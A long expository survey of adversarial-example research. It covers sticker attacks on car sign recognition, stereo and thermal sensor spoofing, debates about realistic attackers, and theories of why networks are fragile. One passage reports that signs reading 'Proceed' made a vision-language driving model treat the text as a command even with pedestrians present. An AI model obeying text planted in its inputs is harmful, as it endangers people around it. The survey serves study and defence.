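These results became the standard illustration of the danger to self-driving cars, but the test was easier than a real attack. The team cropped every image by hand around the sign. With a partly random crop, the success rates fell to about 70% and 60%, although the networks still got 90% and 100% of the images wrong in some way. A car also has to find the sign in a wide street scene before classifying it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues found that the altered signs didn't fool leading object detectors, which do both jobs. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their attack worked on a detector.

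### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In the first large test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on four recent cars from best-selling US brands. Each attack used stickers to keep the system from detecting a sign.

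Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so the team designed the stickers using two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. The team tested all 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector three times each.

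Of the 30 combinations, two worked every time and 28 failed every time, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the transfer tests of the original papers. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, so the low average understates the risk for that car. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues had transferred less than 20% of the time in the original tests, yet one version of it fooled this car on all three runs. The attack with the highest success rate in the original tests, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

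Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only four of those brands, one model each.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason the attacks failed, which they call spatial memorization. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attack works 90% of the time and the car gets ten independent chances to detect the sign, the sign stays hidden only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough.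 Over ten chances, an attack that works 10% of the time would succeed 65% of the time. Real chances aren't independent, since successive frames are similar, but the effect can be large. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, roughly, to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the only car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed stop signs had it. The stickers may have transferred poorly to networks that the researchers couldn't inspect.

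Missing a stop sign also does not necessarily cause a crash, because a self-driving car can still detect cross traffic and brake (Ismail, 2026, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*).

### Stripes, heat and distance

Judging distance isn't classification, but it can fail in a similar way. Many cars, drones and robots use stereo vision, in which two cameras side by side photograph the same scene. The system finds each point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. Nearby points shift more:

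$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{focal length} \times \text{gap between cameras}}{\text{shift}} .$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 20 cm apart, a point 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the two images. On a striped surface, each stripe looks like the next, so the system may match a stripe with its neighbour. If the stripes are 5 pixels apart, it may then measure a shift of 25 pixels and place the surface at 8 metres.

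The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which a team under Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made an autonomous vehicle's perception system judge part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and tested its defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled site.

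The university's September 2026 announcement gives no success rates, which matters because earlier patterns often worked better on a computer than on the road. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a pattern made by simply repeating an optimised texture misleads stereo systems in digital tests but performs poorly as a physical object. *DoubleStar* describes a long-range attack that uses lens flare, rather than a printed pattern, to make a stereo camera detect an obstacle that isn't there.

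Rampazzi stresses that the problem doesn't require an attacker, because a fence or a row of evenly spaced objects can also form a repeating pattern. Thermal cameras have a comparable weakness. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026) reports that nearby heat sources could make a vehicle miss a real obstacle or detect one that doesn't exist.

### Attackers who don't hide

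Researchers who disguise stickers as graffiti assume that the attacker wants to go unnoticed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes nobody could see, and found no compelling example. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker could make only small changes to a given input, often citing security as the reason.

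Real attackers usually have more freedom than someone who must start with a fixed image and change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will accept a worse picture if they can still follow the fight. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, and the author of a malicious program can rewrite any part of it as long as it still works.

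This argument weakens the example of stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign. Anyone who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. Wind also knocks signs down, so a car's designers must plan for missing signs whether or not stickers can fool the classifier.

An attacker may not need to alter any inputs, because she can submit ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Salvatore and colleagues, for example, misclassifies about one unaltered image in 19. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

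Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence for handwritten digits at the time, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. When they changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still legible. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled it, typically after six queries.

Some recent demonstrations are just as conspicuous. At the Def Con security conference, Bill Swearingen presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in printed geometric patterns. According to Money.it's *Le auto invisibili sono possibili?*, surveillance cameras filmed the car normally, but the software analysing the video didn't detect it. He wanted privacy, which ordinary drivers may want too. Gilmer and colleagues had doubted that anyone would use an adversarial licence plate to avoid a traffic fine, since a person would check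 the photograph if the software misread the plate. A driver trying to escape automatic tracking is more likely to succeed, because often no person will check. The driver may still get into legal trouble, as the headline of Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) warns drivers in Florida.

Driving systems that can read text can also be attacked through signs. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University placed signs with words such as "Proceed" in view of a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The model treated the words as a command, even with pedestrians on the crossing. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un'auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* reports a success rate of 81.8% in the driving tests. The team used general-purpose models and a small robotic car, so the result is more a warning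 about future designs than evidence about cars now on sale.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics, so security teams haven't prioritised defences against adversarial examples. When they presented the work in 2023, they said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found none caused by an adversarial example. They also examined data from a company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify 9,000 pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

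Neither search could have found every skilled attacker. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed a good gradient attack, which would make the detector confidently wrong. A successful attack that nobody recognises won't appear in a database of incidents. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they could not yet prove their claim.

They also give reasons why computing gradients may not be worth an attacker's effort. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past them all. The first layers block attacks that rely on many queries, and a delayed response makes it harder to learn from each attempt. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field.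 Researchers usually count an attacker's queries but not her working hours, which may cost her more.

Later work adds little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intruders, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real cases are lacking. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. Some were the work of academics with no malicious intent, and others would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. People routinely try to get spam, phishing and pirated video past classifiers, but documented crimes that relied on a computed perturbation are very hard to find.

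An attacker can search for adversarial inputs without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that she could try random changes and keep the best one at each step.

### Why small changes still matter

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagreed with part of it and said so in the text. He regards research on small changes to inputs as basic research that may later help security. He also thinks the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces only one altered image for each original, a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet most undefended networks fail on these images.

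Goodfellow would choose a model based on how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. By that measure, the undefended model is better for classifying most holiday photographs, but perhaps not for filtering spam.

A classifier must also resist small changes to be robust against an attacker who can make any change that preserves the content, because she can choose a tiny one. Passing a test with small changes proves much less than failing one, as the digit defence showed. The argument also applies only to attackers who control the file, because someone sticking tape on an object can't adjust 3,072 colour values separately. Eykholt and colleagues defend white-box tests on similar grounds, arguing that designers of future defences need to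 know what a powerful attacker can do, and that she might learn a good deal about a car's network by reverse engineering it.

Attacks can also help safety researchers find rare failures. In ordinary test drives, it might take years to encounter a fence that makes a car brake for no reason, but a researcher looking for misleading patterns may find one in an afternoon. She still has to estimate how often cars will pass such a fence, because the attack's success rate doesn't measure that.

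## Do adversarial examples follow from the shape of decision boundaries?

Gradient attacks work because a trained network misclassifies some images that are very close to ones it classifies correctly. Several researchers explain this closeness by where the decision boundary lies relative to the images, but Salvatore and colleagues note that the field hasn't reached a consensus.

### Networks that are too linear

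Szegedy and colleagues suspected that networks were too nonlinear, with tiny pockets of error scattered near every image. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks were too linear. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so many small aligned changes to the input should add up in a deep network much as they do in a linear score.

If deep networks behave almost linearly, a single step along the gradient should often fool them. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, one such step with ε = 0.1 gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%. Linearity also explains why a deliberately chosen change does far more damage than random noise, and why linear classifiers are vulnerable too.

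Local linearity explains less well why many small steps work better than one big step. If a network were linear around an image, the first gradient would already give the best direction, and recomputing it would not help. Salvatore and colleagues interpret the success of attacks such as PGD as a sign that curvature matters.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the linearity argument itself. The effect of an aligned change grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score that the change must reverse. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels, then again with the digits enlarged to 200 × 200. To fool it on 99% of test digits, they needed a change of ℓ2 length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so fifty times as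 many pixels made the classifier no easier to fool. Linearity still explains why the gap between chosen and random changes grows with the number of pixels, but not why the chosen changes can be so small.

They also showed that linearity alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples, by building a problem in which a linear classifier has none. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives equal weight to every pixel in the right half. The smallest change that flips its answer turns black into light grey, which would also change a person's answer.

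Goodfellow and colleagues didn't think deep networks had to be vulnerable. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can in principle keep its output nearly constant around each training image and still give different images different classes, but ordinary training doesn't require this.

### Tilted boundaries

Photographs fill very little of the cube of possible images, most of which look like static. Researchers usually picture natural images as lying on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper in a room. The test score depends only on where the decision boundary crosses this surface, not on the angle at which it crosses.

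Suppose cats lie on the left half of a sheet of paper and dogs on the right, with an upright wall between them. A cat 10 cm from the wall must move 10 cm to cross it. If the wall leans over until it is almost flat, still cutting the paper along the same line, every cat and dog remains on the correct side, but a short move off the paper now crosses the wall. When the wall leans θ degrees from upright, the cat's shortest distance to it is 10 cos θ cm, which is 1.6 cm at 81° and 0.17 cm at 89°.

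This idea is called boundary tilting. Real data also vary a little in the thin direction, so tilting the boundary changes the predicted class of some images. Tanay and Griffin calculated how many for normally distributed data whose variance in the thin direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Tilting from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the images.

They think overfitting causes the tilt. If an upright boundary, meaning one halfway between the average images of the two classes, misclassifies a few training images, the classifier can often separate them by relying on minute differences in the thin direction. To test this, they replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise. With regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the classifier made some training errors and its boundary leaned about 3°. Without the penalty, it fitted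 every training image and its boundary leaned about 87°. The adversarial changes became barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks, although the classifier was still linear. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty in stages increased the boundary's angle from about 4° to 83°.

For deep networks, boundary tilting is only a hypothesis, and some evidence counts against the overfitting part of it. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that standard remedies for overfitting, such as averaging several models, didn't make networks significantly less vulnerable. Overfitting to particular images also doesn't easily explain why adversarial digits transfer between networks trained on different halves of the data.

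The penalty didn't reliably protect even linear classifiers. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel beforehand, a routine step, the classifier did well on the test digits, but its boundary still tilted by about 86°. They admitted they didn't know how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) makes the related conjecture that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, removes the tilt. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so if the boundary were upright, the gradient would run along the sheet, and an attack would have to make a cat look more like a dog. Attacks on robust networks often do look like this, but so did attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense that failed.

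### Dimples

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, suggest that the boundary runs almost parallel to the sheet nearly everywhere. In their account, training first draws the boundary close to the sheet, then presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes just below one class and just above the other. This happens because dimples are easier to learn than a boundary perpendicular to the sheet, and because training doesn't penalize errors off the sheet. The shortest way to change the classifier's answer is then a small step off the sheet, in a direction unrelated to how the other class looks.

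In a simulation with a flat sheet of data inside a three-dimensional cube, a small network did learn a dimpled boundary. For CIFAR-10, the team could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the training data and then levelled off. But the distance was already small before training, because in so many dimensions even a random boundary passes close to most points. The measurements are therefore weak evidence that training pulls the boundary toward the images.

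The model also predicts that attacks will leave the sheet almost at right angles. To test this, the team approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each CIFAR-10 image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. An attack confined to the sheet had to move an image 6.2 times as far as an unrestricted attack did, while one confined to directions off the sheet had to move it only 1% further.

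Much of this would happen by chance. If 128 of 3,072 dimensions lie along the sheet, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to it. For a flat boundary with random orientation, an attack confined to the sheet would have to travel about $\sqrt{3072/128} \approx 4.9$ times as far as an unrestricted one. The table compares the ratio expected by chance with the measured ratio for each dataset.

| Dataset | Extra distance along the sheet, measured | Expected by chance |
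|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.6 times | 7 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Only the CIFAR-10 network was more sensitive off the sheet than chance would predict. The results therefore fit the simpler view that most directions lead off the sheet because it has so few dimensions. The approximation was also rough. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between the CIFAR-10 images and their rebuilt versions, compared with about 0.3 between the images and their adversarial examples. The model also doesn't explain transfer, which Shamir and colleagues list as the main open problem.

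### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If adversarial examples exist only because the decision boundary is badly placed off the data manifold, images on the manifold should be safe. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this with letters they generated from 1,000 fonts by shifting, rotating, scaling and slanting them at random, so they knew the manifold exactly. They ran one attack on the pixels and another on the settings that produce a letter, such as its rotation.

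The pixel attack moved images off the manifold almost at right angles, and the closest valid letter to the altered image was nearly always the original one. The attack on the settings produced legitimate letters that the network misclassified, such as an A at a particular slant, but these examples were much harder to find. On real data with an approximate manifold, this attack also made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

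Stutz and colleagues regard the examples on the manifold as ordinary test errors that an attacker has searched for. More training data reduced them but had little effect on robustness to the pixel attack. An adversarial example therefore doesn't have to leave the manifold, but leaving it may still explain the noise-like changes that people can't see.

### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close, given how often networks fail on noisy images. Add to every colour value of an image an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance $d$, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions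 the image has. The share of noisy copies that cross the boundary is therefore

$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $t$.

If σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the boundary is about 0.23 away, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. A classifier that is correct under 99% of these random changes therefore fails under a chosen change about 24 times smaller. The noise gets longer as dimensions are added, while the distance to the boundary stays the same. In three dimensions, the noise would have a typical length of only about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary.

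Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so the team checked whether the formula still held. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. Adversarially trained networks departed furthest from the line. Their boundaries were further away than their error rates in noise predicted.

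A theorem about Gaussian noise makes the link stricter. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no curved boundary can keep errors farther away at the same error rate. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit. The theorem applies to typical noisy copies, not to the clean image at their centre. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a related link between errors and distance on a simple artificial dataset. A later section covers theorems of this kind.

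These results mean that we don't need pockets or other strange shapes in the decision boundary to explain adversarial examples, but we do need to explain why networks misclassify noisy images that people can still recognise. The link between adversarial examples and errors in noise also provides a test of defences. If a defence appears to push errors further away but the network makes just as many mistakes in noise, the defence may only be hiding the gradient.

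### The dimension of a class

Salvatore and colleagues put the blame on the sheer extent of what a network accepts as a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that it assigns to the class with high confidence:

$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\},$$

where $D$ is the number of colour values. To sample this set, they start from an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in the class, much as PGD does but with no budget, until the confidence passes 0.9. They take up to a million samples for a class.

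They measure dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, the variances of the samples along the principal directions, which are perpendicular axes chosen to line up with the spread of the data:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 20 if the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if one direction accounts for nearly all the variation.

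For each sample, the two-nearest-neighbours method divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. On a surface of dimension $d$, the chance that this ratio exceeds $r$ is $r^{-d}$, so the median ratio is 2 on a line but only about 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The researchers fit $d$ to the observed ratios. In high dimensions even a million samples are too few and the estimate comes out low, so they report it as a lower bound.

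The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, and about 10 for the natural images of a class. The second method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. Most of the network's samples look like static to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently accepts exponentially many images that a person would not.

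The comparison is slightly imperfect because the figures of 10 and 20 describe collections of photographs, not every image that a person would accept. A person can still recognise a cat after someone adds faint noise to every pixel, so the set of images that people would call cats also extends a little way in all 3,072 directions. The gap is probably real, because people don't see cats in static, but nobody has measured the set of images that people would accept in the same way.

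### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a class as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6, and the ellipsoid can't help to close the gap in any direction it doesn't extend into. Each missing dimension therefore adds 1/6. The second term is the distance still left, within the ellipsoid's own dimensions, if it is too small to reach the point.

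In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, four times the ℓ2 length of the largest change allowed by the usual budget. In this model, high dimension can bring a class close to everything, provided that the class is also large. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but an $R$ of 1 would have an expected squared distance of about 468.

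The team then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. As predicted, more robust networks tended to have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and lower-dimensional manifolds tended to lie further from a random image. The squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but strongly correlated with those from noise.

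Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from random noise, but only for classes with a participation ratio of roughly 80 to 140. These results are hard to reconcile with Shamir and colleagues' claim that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples and leaves the boundary largely unchanged.

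But the relationship is loose. Another network had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples were unrecognisable. A network can evidently become much more robust while some of its classes still fill almost the whole space.

### CLIP and ImageNet

Training on ten fixed labels might have caused the high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues repeated the test on CLIP, a model trained to match images with their descriptions. They sampled images that CLIP scored at least 0.6 for how well they fit a text. At CIFAR-10 size, the participation ratio was 2,650 for images sampled to fit "a photo of a cat", compared with 10 for real cat photographs. At CLIP's normal size of 150,528 colour values, the ratio was above 135,000, compared with about 20 for natural images.

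A meaningless string of letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", so the dimension doesn't reflect how complex a concept is. The threshold was unusually strict, because natural images typically score only about 0.3 on simple descriptions. The samples get far higher CLIP scores than real photographs, even though they look like noise.

On ImageNet, a standard network with a clean accuracy of 76.52% had a participation ratio above 130,000 in the nine classes tested, compared with about 20 for natural images. Among robust ImageNet networks, dimension again fell as robust accuracy rose. To save computing time, the team used a confidence threshold of 0.8 and measured dimension only by the participation ratio.

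### Cause or correlation?

In the ellipsoid model, changing only the dimension $d$ changes the distance, so dimension is a cause. The evidence from real networks is only correlational, because none of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds. Adversarial training, the dominant defence on RobustBench, could lower the dimension and raise robustness without the first causing the second.

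Part of the correlation between dimension and distance may also come from how the samples are made. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies almost equally in every direction, and moves only until the network's confidence is high. If a slight change is enough, the samples are still nearly random noise, so their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. A short distance therefore produces a high measured dimension, whatever the shape of the rest of the manifold.

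The fixed threshold causes a similar difficulty. Robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident in their correct answers, while standard ones are often above 95%, so a threshold of 0.9 is much harder for a robust network to reach. Dividing a network's logits by a constant greater than 1 shrinks the set of images above the threshold without changing any prediction, so the measured dimension could fall with no gain in robustness. Comparing networks at thresholds matched to their usual confidence would help separate the effect of robustness from that of lower confidence.

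Tanay and Griffin have stronger causal evidence, because they changed the regularisation and the boundary tilted, but they showed this only in linear classifiers. Ford and colleagues also intervened, on deep networks. Training with noise moved errors further from the inputs, and adversarial training reduced errors in noise. But for a flat boundary, the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error measure the same thing, so any training that moves the boundary away must improve both. The results therefore don't mean that errors in noise cause adversarial examples.

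One could test the dimension hypothesis directly by training a network to have low-dimensional perceptual manifolds without showing it any attacked images, then measuring its robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues argue that other training methods could reduce the dimension, but they haven't reported such an experiment.

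## Do adversarial examples follow from what networks learn?

Decision boundaries may tilt, dimple or enclose too much, but these shapes don't explain what a network has learned that puts its boundary there. One proposed explanation is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the class but that people can't see. Another is that networks store more concepts than they have room for, so the concepts interfere with one another.

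### Useful features that break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that ordinary training selects only for accuracy. If a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as a tail or a pair of ears does, the network will use the texture too.

Their definitions cover a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has done her worst within the budget:

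$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a positive first average and a negative second one. It helps on unaltered images, but an attacker can alter an image so that the feature counts against the right answer.

Suppose two measurements separate cats from dogs. Measurement A averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sign of A gives the right class 84% of the time, and the sign of B more than 99% of the time. After scaling, their usefulness is 0.71 and 0.93. If an attacker can move each measurement by 0.1, A's worst-case usefulness falls to 0.64 and B's to −0.93. Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general result for two normally distributed classes, where the vulnerability comes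 from a mismatch between the data's scale and the norm that limits the attacker.

### Rebuilding the training images

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should produce a robust network without any special training. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each CIFAR-10 training image, say a cat, they did the following:

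1. Record the cat's activations in the network's last layer before the class scores.
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Change that image by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations as the cat.
4. Label the result "cat" and add it to a new training set.

The new image contains what the robust network uses to recognise the cat. Everything else comes from the random image and carries no information about the label. As a control, the team built a second set in the same way, but with a standard network in place of the robust one. They then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on the original test images, with attacks limited in the ℓ2 norm.

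| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with the standard network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller budget, so robustness depends on the training data as well as the network and the training method. But the rebuilt images gave much less robustness than adversarial training. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images probably did not just encode the filter's weights.

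### Learning from wrong labels

In the second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to alter each training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, or about two steps out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested the network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

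In one version, the researchers picked each wrong class at random, and the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In a stricter version, they shifted every label to the next class, so that cats were labeled "deer" and dogs were labeled "frog". The new network still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. On a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal, the network got 87.9% right in the first version and 64.4% in the second.

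In the stricter version, every training image labelled "frog" shows a dog, plus a faint pattern that made the first network classify it as a frog. If that pattern were only a quirk of the first network, real photographs of frogs would not contain it. The new network would then classify frogs by their shape, which was labelled "horse" in training, and get almost every test image wrong. It can classify frogs correctly only if real photographs of them also contain the pattern.

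*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss features that networks use because our eyesight is too coarse or we can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images using only their finest-scale component, which looks meaningless to a person.

### The 2019 objections

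The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies from the original team, as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Three of the comments are relevant to the experiment with wrong labels.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the attack might also have moved visible features towards the new label. Say a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. Random labels are initially uncorrelated with the feature, but the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the new label in every image, and a new network could learn from that small change. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten provably robust features. With the random labels, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. (Goh compares this with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result.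 The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) With the shifted labels, it reached only 6.81%, below chance, because the visible features in that dataset strongly indicate the wrong class. The result with shifted labels is therefore the reliable one.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was only learning, through the first network's labels, what the first network had already learned, a process known as distillation. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this is much the same as their own hypothesis. A network can pass on a useful feature this way only if it has learned one. If the attack had exploited mere quirks of the first network, what the new network learned would not have helped it classify real photographs.

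Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features at all. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network, $f$, while keeping ten others, $f_i$, on the right answer. With $t$ for the target class, his attack minimises

$$L_f(x', t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L_{f_i}(x', y).$$

He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table gives his results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

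| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a fresh network | Clean images right after training on the altered ones | Clean images given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His examples fooled their target network almost every time, but they hardly ever fooled another network, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. However, the second term also pushes the image towards its true class, so it may add faint patterns of that class as well as avoiding those of the target class. The PGD row shows that in this replication the trained network followed the visible content more often than the faint pattern, although ℓ2 attacks reversed the order, at 33.2% right and 27.3% shifted.

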